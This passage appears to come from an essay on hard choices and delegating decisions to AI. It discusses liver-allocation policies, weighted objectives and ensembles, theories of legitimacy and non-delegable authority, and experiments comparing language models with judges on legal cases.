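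One of his main cases is the allocation of donated livers. If a liver can travel anywhere in the country, the sickest patients have a better chance of getting one and the differences between regions shrink. But longer journeys cost more and can damage the organ. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues (2020) used historical American data to simulate hundreds of possible policies. For each, they recorded the number of deaths, the differences in access between regions, the distance organs travelled and how sick the recipients were.

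Suppose a program has to choose between two policies, and only deaths and unequal access between regions matter. Policy A leads to 1,000 deaths a year and a regional gap of 30 points on some scale of access. Policy B leads to 1,040 deaths and a gap of 10. The program can compute a weighted sum, deaths plus *w* times the gap, and pick the policy with the lower score. The weight *w* is the number of deaths treated as equal to one point of the gap.

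| Weight *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,030 | 1,050 | A |
| 2 | 1,060 | 1,060 | Tie |
| 3 | 1,090 | 1,070 | B |

Once somebody has chosen the weights *w*, the program can rank any two policies or score them as equal. Decision theorists call this property completeness. Incommensurable options violate it, so using a weighted sum means assuming from the start that no options are incommensurable.

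The tie at *w* = 2 means that the two policies are equally good, which is different from a hard choice. If surgeons find a way to save five more lives under policy A, its score falls to 1,055 and it ranks first. If the policies were incommensurable, we would still be undecided after that improvement. So adding "tie" as a third possible answer does not help the program to identify a hard choice.

A program can also do without weights and list the undominated options, those that no other option matches on every objective and beats on at least one. The list includes both policies, since A has fewer deaths and B has a smaller gap. But it would also include a policy C with 3,000 deaths and a gap of 9, which hardly anyone would choose over B. Two undominated policies may also be exactly equal in value. This method removes dominated options but, as Wang argues, does not identify which of the remaining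 choices are hard.

In the liver study, the researchers drew up the list of policies and left people to choose among them. An algorithm can then rank the patients. One of the simulated policies ranks them by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. If the penalty is one point per 100 miles, a patient with an urgency of 30 who lives 200 miles away scores 28, and one with an urgency of 33 who lives 600 miles away scores 27. The first patient gets the liver. The people who set the penalty have already made a choice that a doctor might find agonising, and they made it without knowing about either patient.

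This division of labour is close to the one Moor wanted, in which people set the priorities among values and computers may do the rest. So hard choices give us a reason to keep people in charge of the trade-off, but they don't show that a person has to decide who gets each liver.

### Does it matter if a machine never hesitates?

Wang calls a machine's failure to recognise hard choices the identification problem, and he thinks it causes three kinds of trouble. One is that nobody can give a machine the correct weights if no exact weights are correct. This holds even if all ethicists agree with complete certainty about what matters, because they may also agree that there is no exact exchange rate between deaths and regional fairness.

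Another is that we might reasonably distrust such a machine. If Sartre's student had chosen without difficulty, we would think something was wrong with him. This is a weaker point, since we also trust a good surgeon partly because she doesn't agonise. We want an official to notice what the losing side loses, and she can do that without hesitating for long.

The third problem affects machines that learn from human choices. Suppose a committee picks policy B. An analyst who assumes the committee had a definite preference will infer that *w* is at least 2, and may train a system on that estimate. But the committee may have had no preference and picked B arbitrarily, or formed a preference only after months of argument. The data would look the same in all three cases.

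Wang concedes that ordinary computer programs have never recognised hard choices either, and that people have mostly been happy with those programs. He thinks the problem matters more for AI because people use it more widely and supervise it less closely. He makes this point against Chang, who he thinks assumes that a machine which chooses for us must find the same choices hard as we do. Chang defines hard choices by the reasons an agent has, which Wang thinks is unhelpful because no existing machine responds to reasons. For example, a self-driving car may reliably avoid endangering pedestrians without having a reason to.

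### Several scores instead of one

Wang also suggests a way to solve the identification problem. He borrows from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury. Each juror has a clear, permissible ranking of the options, and if the jurors disagree, the options are incommensurable. A machine could copy this with an ensemble, a set of scoring formulas with slightly different weights, and treat a choice as hard unless all the formulas agree.

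If the three jurors use weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the liver policies, they disagree about A and B, so the machine flags the choice. If surgeons save five more lives under A, the juror with a weight of 3 still prefers B, scoring A at 1,070 and B at 1,085, and the choice remains hard. If surgeons save 25 more, all three jurors prefer A. The ensemble therefore passes the small improvement test, which a single score cannot do.

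Wang has not tested this proposal, and someone would still have to choose the range of weights. If the designers allowed only weights from 1 to 1.5, every juror would prefer A from the start and nobody would learn that the choice was hard. Still, the proposal weakens Goodman's claim of a hard limit, because each juror is an ordinary objective function and a designer can use several of them to represent a hard choice that one score alone can't.

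A machine that recognises a hard choice may still be unable to resolve it, which Wang defines as moving from no preference to a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new. The machine could toss a coin or fall back on one juror's weights, but it would then be selecting an option without forming a preference. People can reconsider what they want. Wang takes it as a fact, though he cannot prove it, that no known technology lets a machine change its objectives in a comparable way. Some systems can adjust their own goals to a limited extent, but only through a process that people design for human purposes. Wang calls this inability to resolve hard choices the resolution problem.

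The difference is real, but it may not be a defect in a machine that allocates livers. Wang himself warns that a machine able to revise its goals would be harder to understand and might adopt goals that conflict with ours. Human officials aren't supposed to remake themselves at work either. A transplant official who decided to become the kind of person who cares less about rural patients would be exceeding her authority.

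### Perhaps the choice is only hard to know

This argument assumes that hard choices have no best answer. A minority of philosophers, including Paul Forrester, think that one option is better or the two are equal, and we can't tell which. Suppose the true weight is 2.3 but nobody can discover it. Policy B then scores 1,063 and A scores 1,069, so B is better because the lower score is better. If surgeons save five more lives under A, B is still better by one point. A committee that did not know the weight could be undecided both times, and would then wrongly conclude from the small improvement test that the policies were incommensurable.

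Chang replies with the dessert example. You are the authority on how good the pie tastes to you now, so there is no hidden fact for you to miss. If the improvement is too slight to notice, the cook can add more cream. This is a good answer for desserts, and she argues that it allows the same view of weightier choices. But the relative importance of deaths and regional fairness is not a matter of taste, so the dessert example supports the conclusion about liver policy only by analogy. Wang rejects Forrester's view without arguing against it.

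Others, such as John Broome, think these choices are hard because "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and on this view some options are neither clearly better than others nor clearly not better. Chang objects that we may settle the meaning of a vague word arbitrarily, but should not treat a hard choice that way. A defender of vagueness could reply that any weight within a reasonable range will do. There would then be nothing wrong with a program that used a weight of 2, provided the office had the standing to choose it.

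If hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better, the claim that no single objective function could be right is false. But even if a machine found the true weight of 2.3, it could not prove to us that the weight was correct, so the practical case for letting people choose the policy would hardly change.

### Language models and hard choices

Language models do not fit the argument neatly. Goodman wrote before ChatGPT, and Wang complains that neither he nor Chang deals with the plain fact that an advanced model can tell you a choice is hard and explain why. (Chang's team has since begun a prototype app that uses language models to guide people through hard choices of their own.)

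Wang argues that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday is predicting text, and in doing so plays the part of someone deciding, rather than weighing the two cities itself. He accepts that his argument about optimisers may therefore not apply to it directly, but says that in this case the model isn't really making a choice either. He extends this to models that act as agents. He may be right about the philosophy of mind, but if a benefit office lets a model stop payments, the cleaner loses her money whether or not the model was playing a part.

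His other, more useful point is that studies of how models choose usually assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they can't detect incommensurability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a recent example, found near-perfect completeness in most of the models it examined. But it tested them with single-token choices, roughly one-word answers, which leave little room to say that neither option is better. All but one of the open-weight models also tended to favour whichever option came first.

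Some evidence suggests that models do not have a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) studied seven models on four tasks. Models sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a mixture of several rankings often explained such inconsistencies better than one ranking did. This somewhat resembles the jury in Wang's ensemble, but that system stops and reports a disagreement when its jurors differ. A model with several rankings may give different answers on different occasions, and a person who receives one answer would not know that the model could have given another.

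Measures of a model's uncertainty would not distinguish incommensurability from indifference. Wang notes that a model that gives Lisbon and Barcelona a 50% chance each may lack information or rate them as equal. He thinks one could in theory train a model to predict which choices people find incommensurable, but doubts that it would work in practice, because few people can reliably tell the two apart when labelling the examples.

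### May a machine toss a coin?

Some decisions leave no time to ask a person. A self-driving car would be useless and dangerous if it handed every hard choice to its passenger, so it needs some way to choose.

Chang holds that how the options compare in a hard choice is never enough to justify tossing a coin, though there may be outside reasons to toss one, such as saving time. Wang is less strict, and thinks it would be wrong for Sartre's student to toss a coin but fine for someone choosing a holiday. He adds that random choice takes little time and few resources, and may sometimes be fairer.

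Wang's distinction seems sensible, but the seriousness of a choice is not the only thing that matters. Suppose two patients need the same liver and their claims are incommensurable. A lottery gives each of them a chance, and a hospital could defend it to the patient who loses. Tossing a coin between policies A and B is much harder to defend, because the toss would not justify either the 40 additional deaths under B or the wider regional gap under A. If a hospital uses a lottery for patients, someone should have decided in advance that it was the right procedure and be prepared to say why.

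## Argument: whether delegating a decision gives up authority over it

A hospital that allocates a liver by lottery keeps authority over the decision if it chose the procedure and has to defend it. Critics of AI often say that people who let a machine decide must give up their moral authority. This could mean either that delegating a decision is by definition giving up authority over it, as selling a house is giving up ownership, or that people who delegate tend to lose authority in practice.

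Delegating a decision does not inherently mean giving up authority over it. A woman who hires an agent to sell her flat sets the lowest price she will take, can turn down any offer and can sack the agent. Anyone who thinks delegating to AI is different has to explain what is special about machines, or about certain decisions. The claim that delegating to AI gives up authority in practice is a prediction, and it depends on factors such as how fast the machine works, whether anyone understands it and whether its owners could manage without it.

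Suppose an office uses software to decide whether to stop the cleaner's benefit. If delegating a decision by its nature gives up authority over it, the office lost authority over her case the day it installed the software, even if the software is right and a manager can reverse its decision. If delegation only risks a loss of authority in practice, we need to know what the manager can still do ten years later.

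### Owning a decision

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that something is inherently lost when AI makes high-stakes decisions such as prison sentences, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. A judge who reports an AI's sentence without endorsing it as her own is not acting as a moral agent, and nobody has faced what the sentence means for the defendant. Susienka calls facing this "bearing the moral weight" and thinks we owe it to defendants as part of recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as people.

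She also thinks outsourcing decisions harms those who do it. A judge who has to apply a law to actual people keeps asking whether it is a good law. Even in a smaller decision, an official who has to tell the cleaner that her money will stop is likely to notice that the rule is absurd.

But many human decisions fail Susienka's standard too. An official who stops forty payments in a morning, without meeting any of the claimants, hardly bears the weight of each decision. And a judge could read the evidence, consider the AI's recommendation and decide that she agrees with it, which would make the decision hers. Susienka doubts that such arrangements would protect people, because there would be strong pressure to go along with the machine. That may well be true, but it is a concern about how the arrangements would work in practice.

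She concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option. She also would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, for instance if human courts have a history of treating them unfairly. She wants a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, with public debate to settle which ones.

Delegating a decision could also be disrespectful without giving up authority over it. A court that used software to sentence people might insult every defendant, but it could still set the sentencing rules, reverse any sentence and switch the software off.

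### Decisions that nobody may delegate

The idea that government has a "non-delegable core" goes back to Engin and Hand's *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025). Engin and colleagues have since listed the decisions that belong to it: those that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making these decisions, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the results is not enough.

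Engin and colleagues' reason is that authorisation is a relationship between people. Voters authorise a parliament, which authorises a minister, who authorises officials. If the last link is a machine, the chain ends in something that cannot bear responsibility. Using a second AI to check the first only makes the chain longer. They accept that good software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest, but reply that this improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

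It is less clear why the person who answers for a decision has to be present when it is made. Engin and colleagues themselves write that ministers traditionally bore responsibility for every decision made under their authority. Ministers made very few of those decisions in person, and they could answer for benefit software in the same way.

They consider a similar objection, that people remain in charge because people wrote the rules, and answer that rules written in advance are inadequate for exactly these decisions. This is plausible for taking a child away from its parents. But a fixed fine triggered by a speed camera is also an exercise of coercive power, and its rule covers the case completely. So the answer supports human presence where a decision needs moral judgement that rules can't anticipate, but not everywhere the state uses coercive power.

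The list may also be too broad. Engin and colleagues give a single welfare decision as an example, so an official might have to decide every claim, or at least every refusal.

### Power that nobody can explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines power as one-way control over other people's lives. He thinks we should ask what the powerful use it for, how they use it, and what right they have to it. Good results do not answer the last two questions. Lazar argues that we would have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, just because he is a dictator.

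Lazar argues that when the stakes are high, people govern with proper authority only if a reasonably competent citizen could find out that they do. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She cannot show that she is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority over you.

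If Lazar is right, a benefit office that cannot explain how it reached its decisions lacks the authority to make them, even if they are correct. He compares a society that relies on models it doesn't understand to someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person has less control over her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good.

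The office has to be able to show which rule it applied, what evidence it used, and whether similar cases got similar answers, but it does not have to explain the billions of numbers in a model. It should also know whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people designed and authorised the system. Lazar thinks the office owes this mainly to the public as a whole, so it need not send everyone a personal explanation as long as it could provide one. In the cleaner's case, stating the rule "we count wages on the day they arrive" would reveal the fault at once.

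One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would rather take a drug that works for unknown reasons than a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that researchers can test drugs in trials, and that doctors and patients usually want the same thing. But nobody can check whether a jailed defendant would have offended if the judge had released him. Benefit decisions fall in between. An auditor can check whether the software added up the cleaner's wages correctly, but no test can show whether mercy should have outweighed equal treatment.

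Another objection is that people cannot really explain their decisions either. Lazar answers that an institution can describe its procedures and evidence without analysing anyone's private motives. This is a good reply, but defenders of automation can use it too, because software can keep the same records. Lazar accepts that current technology can provide the explanations he wants. His argument therefore requires that delegated decisions be explained, but does not rule out delegation.

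### Rule by algorithm

Danaher is more pessimistic in *The Threat of Algocracy*. By algocracy he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, not one in which computers seize power, and he thinks such systems can have real virtues. His main concern is opacity, which he distinguishes from secrecy because people might be unable to understand a system even if the government published everything about it.

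He adapts an argument that the philosopher David Estlund made about rule by experts:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by whether they reach them.
2. Some people are better than others at knowing what those outcomes are.
3. A procedure is more likely to be legitimate if those people make the decisions.
4. So we should give them authority.

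If an algorithm knows better than any person, the same reasoning favours giving authority to the algorithm. Danaher thinks that legitimacy also depends on whether people can understand decisions and take part in them, so a gain in accuracy may come at a cost. An official may have a veto but no basis for using it, because the system relies on factors too complex for her to follow. He argues that resisting such systems would be undesirable, and that it would be hard to adapt to them in a way that preserves a meaningful role for people. (A later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, is more balanced and argues that government by algorithm can free people as well as enslave them.)

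*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues, against Danaher, that opacity is not a fault in itself and makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. That seems right. Few people mind that they can't follow the software that times traffic lights, but a claimant who gets no reasons for a decision cannot prepare an appeal.

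The paper also argues that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so standards meant for human rulers apply to them with less force. This excuses the office too easily. Even if the software owes the cleaner nothing, the people who run it owe her reasons, just as they would if they used a clerk.

### Why public acceptance is not enough

Even if most people are happy with the benefit software, that does not make it legitimate, as Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) point out in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean that people believe an institution's power is rightful. But people can be wrong, and Volkswagen and Enron both had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people get used to them and tend to think of them as objective, and companies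 often keep the details secret.

Making good decisions does not give someone the right to make them. You might be much better than your friend at managing his money, and care about him, but you still have no right to take over his bank account. Stone and Mittelstadt think many writers on automated decisions miss this when they treat accuracy, fairness or efficiency as the source of legitimacy.

They consider three better candidates, including consent and public reason. Consent works only if people know what they are agreeing to and could reasonably refuse. The cleaner cannot reasonably refuse, because there is no other benefit office to claim from. Public reason requires governments to justify their basic rules in terms that no reasonable citizen would reject. This may help with basic rights, but it is too general to settle how many harmless defendants a court may lock up to stop one dangerous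 one.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. This does not require voters to make technical decisions. For example, a parliament can license insurers and forbid them to discriminate without setting anyone's premium. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that real democracies fall well short of equal influence, but think imperfect authorisation still provides some legitimacy.

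Public opinion matters because it puts pressure on institutions and voters can act on it, but it does not determine what authority an office has. If 80% of people tell a pollster that they trust the software, the office does not gain any powers that parliament withheld. A crowd outside the building does not prove that the office lacks authority either.

Automation can also give power to people whom nobody authorised. The contractor who builds the benefit software may decide that wages count on the day they reach the bank, which settles the cleaner's case. In a real example from Lazar, governments left copyright enforcement largely to online platforms, which remove too much material because this reduces their legal risk. He argues that the platforms are in effect rewriting copyright law without any authority.

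### How legislatures delegate

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI systems with American government agencies. Congress cannot easily judge an agency's technical work, and the agency may drift from the purpose Congress gave it. Someone who supervises a very capable AI has much the same problems.

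American law has several ways of dealing with them:

- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and cannot simply hand over its power.
- If a question is important enough, Congress must delegate it explicitly.
- Agencies making new rules must notify the public and consider its comments.
- They must give their true reasons for a decision, and may not make up better ones afterwards.
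- Courts can check whether an agency considered the evidence, even if the judges cannot tell whether it reached the right answer.

Congress can also change or repeal the law that gave an agency its powers, so it is hard to argue that delegating to a more expert body inherently gives up authority.

Caputo suggests that an AI could research and propose the level of risk at which a company must test a new system thoroughly, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. He would consider reserving some matters, such as the rules for autonomous AI in the military, for people or for AI under close human direction.

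The comparison between an agency and software is weakest on punishment. The people who run an agency can lose their jobs or be humiliated at a public hearing, and that risk helps keep them honest. Nobody can threaten software with these penalties, although we can threaten the people who deploy it.

The rule about true reasons is also harder to enforce on a language model, which can write persuasive reasons that had little to do with its decision. Caputo hopes that research into how models work will eventually give us more insight into their reasons than we have into people's. Until then, an office that relies on a model's written reasons cannot be sure it is following the rule. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and American law on agencies is changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that empower them, which at least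 shows that courts can take power back from experts.

Moor and the researchers who simulated liver-allocation policies similarly wanted people to set the policy and a machine to apply it. One objection is that applying a policy involves making further policy, as the contractor did by defining when wages count. Another is that the people in charge may stop hearing about cases where their policy gives the wrong result. Some clerks applying the income limit might have phoned head office about late wages, whereas software can stop the payments without anyone noticing the pattern. The office can reduce this problem by having staff read a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed.

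### When delegation becomes abdication

Legal powers over a machine have little effect if nobody can use them. In *New open-access article*, a summary of his paper on language models, Mühlhoff (2026) classifies uses of these models by how much judgement people delegate and how much control they keep over the knowledge behind the decision. One of his case studies is a public authority that terminates contracts.

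Suppose an official reads a file, decides to end a contract and asks a model to improve her letter. Her colleague uploads the file unread and asks for a termination letter. Both use the same chat window and sign similar letters, but only the colleague has delegated the decision. Mühlhoff thinks delegation risks becoming moral abdication when people lack control of the underlying knowledge, do not judge independently, or cannot justify the result and take responsibility for it.

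This may be too strict if it applies to each person separately. A health minister who follows an epidemiologist's advice cannot check his knowledge herself, but we don't normally say she has abdicated. She can, however, ask another epidemiologist, so perhaps an institution needs an independent source of judgement somewhere, even if not every user has one.

Officials can also lose control over decisions when they have too little time to review them. Suppose the software proposes to stop 2,400 payments a day, and two officials, each working eight hours, split the cases that need approval. Each official has 24 seconds per case. They are allowed to overrule the software, but they don't have time to find out, for example, that a payslip was late.

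Improving the software can make this worse. Engin and Hand call this the accountability-capability paradox. As a system gets better, people have less reason to second-guess it, until they defer to it on everything without having decided to. The office may also come to depend on the system if, for example, it dismisses its experienced staff and the contractor owns the code.

The loss of authority in practice is a serious risk but not inevitable, because all of these problems have remedies, such as hiring more reviewers, buying the code, or having some staff decide cases unaided. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) proposes that agencies be required to show that human oversight improves outcomes before they rely on it, and that the public have a say in whether agencies adopt an algorithm.

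### Less harm and less moral agency

If machines make better decisions than people, why should people keep authority over those decisions? In *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* (*AI & Society*, 2023), Berber compares this question to the old theological puzzle of why a good and all-powerful God would allow evil. One answer is that human free will is valuable enough to outweigh the evil people do with it. Berber asks whether human moral agency is also valuable enough to justify the harm that better machines could prevent.

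Suppose officials wrongly stop 50 out of every 1,000 payments and software wrongly stops only 20. Keeping the officials in charge then means that 30 more people wrongly lose their payments. It would be hard to tell those 30 that they lost their money so that officials could exercise moral judgement, since the benefit goes to the officials rather than to them.

Berber leaves the question open. She considers letting machines decide, no longer using them for such decisions, and having them advise a person who makes the final choice. She finds the last option the most attractive in theory but sees problems with it. The person may not understand the machine's reasons, and patients may die in a medical emergency while waiting for the person to decide. The person may also follow advice they disagree with, because people would blame them more for a mistake made by ignoring it. Berber suggests deciding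 separately for each use. We might accept automation where it would save hundreds of lives, but not where it would only increase profits.

She also argues that we already have a precedent for giving up moral agency, because we let courts settle our disputes instead of taking justice into our own hands. The comparison gives her argument only limited support, because a victim who leaves punishment to a court passes the decision to a judge, who is also a moral agent, whereas full automation would leave nobody making the decision in the individual case.

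If software ruled on individual claims, somebody would still have to decide what it should aim at, how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, and whether to keep using it. These are moral decisions too, and they affect many more people than a ruling on a single claim does. Officials who stop ruling on individual claims but still argue about these questions keep much of their moral agency.

### Six questions about authority

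Authority over a decision consists of several powers, and an office can keep some while losing others. The table uses six questions to help identify which powers the benefit office has kept.

| Question | Authority kept | Authority lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Parliament and the office define "income" | The contractor defines it in the code |
| Who sees the decision? | The cleaner and the auditors can see the rule and the evidence | Only the contractor can see how the system works |
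| Who can contest it? | The cleaner, in time to pay her rent | Nobody, or only people who can afford a long lawsuit |
| Who can overrule it? | An official with enough time, information and permission | A reviewer with 24 seconds per case |
| Who can end the arrangement? | The office, which has trained staff and another way to pay people | Nobody, because no other system can make the payments |
| Who answers for it? | A named person whom Parliament can question and remove | The office blames the contractor, who blames the data |

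The answers need not all be the same person. It is usually better if Parliament sets the standard, the cleaner can contest the result and an independent official can overrule it. The same questions apply to offices without computers, and a clerk who follows secret instructions would fail several of them.

How much each question matters depends on the decision. If the office wrongly stops a payment, it can pay the money later, so a quick appeal may be enough. An appeal cannot help someone an autonomous weapon has killed, so a person must be able to stop the attack beforehand. A patient cannot get back a liver that has gone to someone else, so control over the allocation policy matters more than the right to appeal.

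An office could pass the whole test and still not satisfy Susienka, because it might fully control its software without anyone bearing the moral weight of the cleaner's case. It could also pass and still make bad decisions, as people with authority often do.

Most of the answers should be in contracts, laws and staffing records. It is harder to tell from documents whether the office could really end the arrangement, but the office can find out by switching the software off for a week each year and having its staff decide the claims.

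## Experiments on AI models: how they decide grey-area cases

A benefit office could keep all these powers over its software and still get bad decisions from it. Experiments can help show how well AI models decide grey-area cases, and researchers have run many since 2025. Most give a model a written case, change one detail and see whether the decision changes.

### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal from the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had designed the original experiment, in which 31 US federal judges took part, to find out what influences human judges. In the four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point.

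GPT-4o followed precedent closely, and the defendant's character did not affect its decisions. The judges followed precedent less closely and were influenced by sympathy. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version they told it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. A few failed prompts on one model can't establish that, and later experiments count against it.

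Their next paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a case in which a driver crashes while giving a friend a lift, and the injured friend sues. A court in a third state must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Posner and Saran varied the location of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a strict rule or a flexible standard. They compared GPT-5 with 61 US federal judges. Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said the judges were inconsistent and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

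However, an "error" in this experiment means any departure from the law as written. Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from the textbook answer under a flexible standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. So the result shows that GPT-5 can apply a technical rule without error, which is useful in a benefit office, but it is weak evidence of how well the model handles grey-area cases.

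### Law or justice, as instructed

A much larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), examined conflicts between a rule and a fair result. Its six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and with legal professionals, including judges.

People balanced law and justice, but when Katz and Zamir instructed the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their written reasons. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when the prompt told them to consider sympathy for a party or asked them to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

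If the benefit office tells such a model to apply the regulations, the model stops the payment of the cleaner whose February wages arrived in March. If the office tells it to do what is fair, it pays her, but it may also pay someone who earned twice the limit and has a sad story. In both cases, whoever wrote the instruction has already decided how much weight the rule gets, and nobody reconsiders that for the individual claimant.

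These results could also reflect obedience. If a manager tells a clerk to "follow the law" and she makes an exception, she is disobeying, and some managers would call that a fault. The experiments therefore don't fully distinguish a model that cannot balance law and justice from one that takes its instructions literally. The cleaner gets the same decision either way, but if the model is being literal, better instructions could change it.

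Katz found a similar pattern in contracts. When the other party to a contract faced real hardship, people sometimes gave up their rights and even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right, according to Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*.

### Is formalism a fault?

Posner and Saran think human judges' willingness to depart from the rules is a strength, because following a rule sometimes produces a bad result. They also argue that GPT-4o is a worse judge than professionals because it decided cases like law students, who are themselves worse judges than professionals. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes both points with approval. In a lecture, Posner made the second point by asking the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

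The argument based on the students is weak. Students lack experience, knowledge of procedure and skill at assessing witnesses, and any of these could explain why we don't appoint them as judges. The fact that we don't appoint them therefore doesn't show that their indifference to a defendant's charm is a defect.

The war-crimes experiment is also a poor test of mercy. By Aristotle's test, a judge should ask what the lawmaker would have wanted, and a lawmaker is unlikely to have wanted likeable war criminals to do better on appeal than unlikeable ones. If the defendant's likeability influenced the 31 judges, it seems a merit that it did not affect GPT-4o's decisions. Katz and Zamir's experiments are better evidence of a fault, because in them following the rule conflicts with reaching a just result.

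Posner and Saran concede that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges. They write that whether this made it a better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have failed to settle for centuries. Someone who agrees with Hart that judges make law in borderline cases will probably want a judge who notices when the rules don't settle a case, while someone who distrusts officials' discretion may prefer GPT-4o.

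Posner ended his lecture with evenly balanced cases. In those, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." He wants there to be somebody to argue with, and does not imply that a human would decide better. His argument therefore belongs with the claim about authority, and would still apply if models became perfectly good at balancing law and justice.

He also objected that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its decision. But he described a gap between how human judges justify their rulings in public and how they reach them, which he called the "paradox of the official story". Law students, like models, learn from the public justifications, and a citizen reading a judgment sees only the public justification.

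### Newer models and real cases

All the findings so far come from short written cases in which the facts are already settled, whereas a real official has to find out whether a payslip is genuine. Real judges know that a higher court can reverse them and that someone may go to prison, but judges in an experiment know that nobody will be imprisoned, so the human decisions that the models are compared with are artificial too.

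*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used real criminal cases and newer models. The researchers collected 256 concluded cases from 18 countries, with sound recordings, images and documents. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote out three judgments: the one the court had recorded, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one that relied on grounds the law did not support. The researchers then asked models to decide 128 of the cases, and measured which of the three judgments each model's outcome and sentence came closest to.

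| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

The four commercial models at the top usually came closest to what the court had done. When they missed, they leaned towards formalism, with 39 of their 53 misses nearest to the rigid judgment. The three models at the bottom are open-weight (anyone can download them), and they went wrong in the other direction by relying on grounds that the record did not support. An office that chose a cheaper model to escape formalism might end up with decisions based on unsupported grounds, which would be worse.

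These results are much better than the 2025 experiments suggested, but there are reasons for caution. The models had the candidate statutes and comparable precedents to work from. The court's decision is also an imperfect standard, since courts can be too harsh or too lenient. Finally, GPT-5.6 may have recognised some of the cases, which were public. The researchers changed the names and withheld the outcomes, but its sentence matched the court's exactly in 85% of cases, which is surprisingly high given how often judges differ on sentencing.

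In another test from October 2026, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues examined whether models can reason from a particular view of the law. They used 110 US Supreme Court cases in which the majority and the dissent gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. They described a judge's outlook on fourteen points, such as whether the judge leaned towards natural law (roughly, the view that law depends on morality) or legal positivism (roughly, the view that it depends only on what the authorities have laid down). Without naming the judge, they then asked ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, how that judge would answer.

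With no description of the judge, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time. This may be partly because they remembered the rulings, which date from 2005 to 2025. Each case had one judge from the majority and one who dissented, so a model that knew nothing about the judges would be right half the time. With the descriptions, the models were right 62% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%. The models' accuracy on dissenting judges rose from 9% to 41%.

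Current models can move towards a different way of reading the law if someone describes it, though often not far enough. It is easier to score how well a model predicts a judge's decisions than how well it judges. If a paragraph about legal philosophy can change the model's answer, any office that uses the model needs someone to choose that paragraph, and claimants will want to know who chose it.

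### Who gets the kidney

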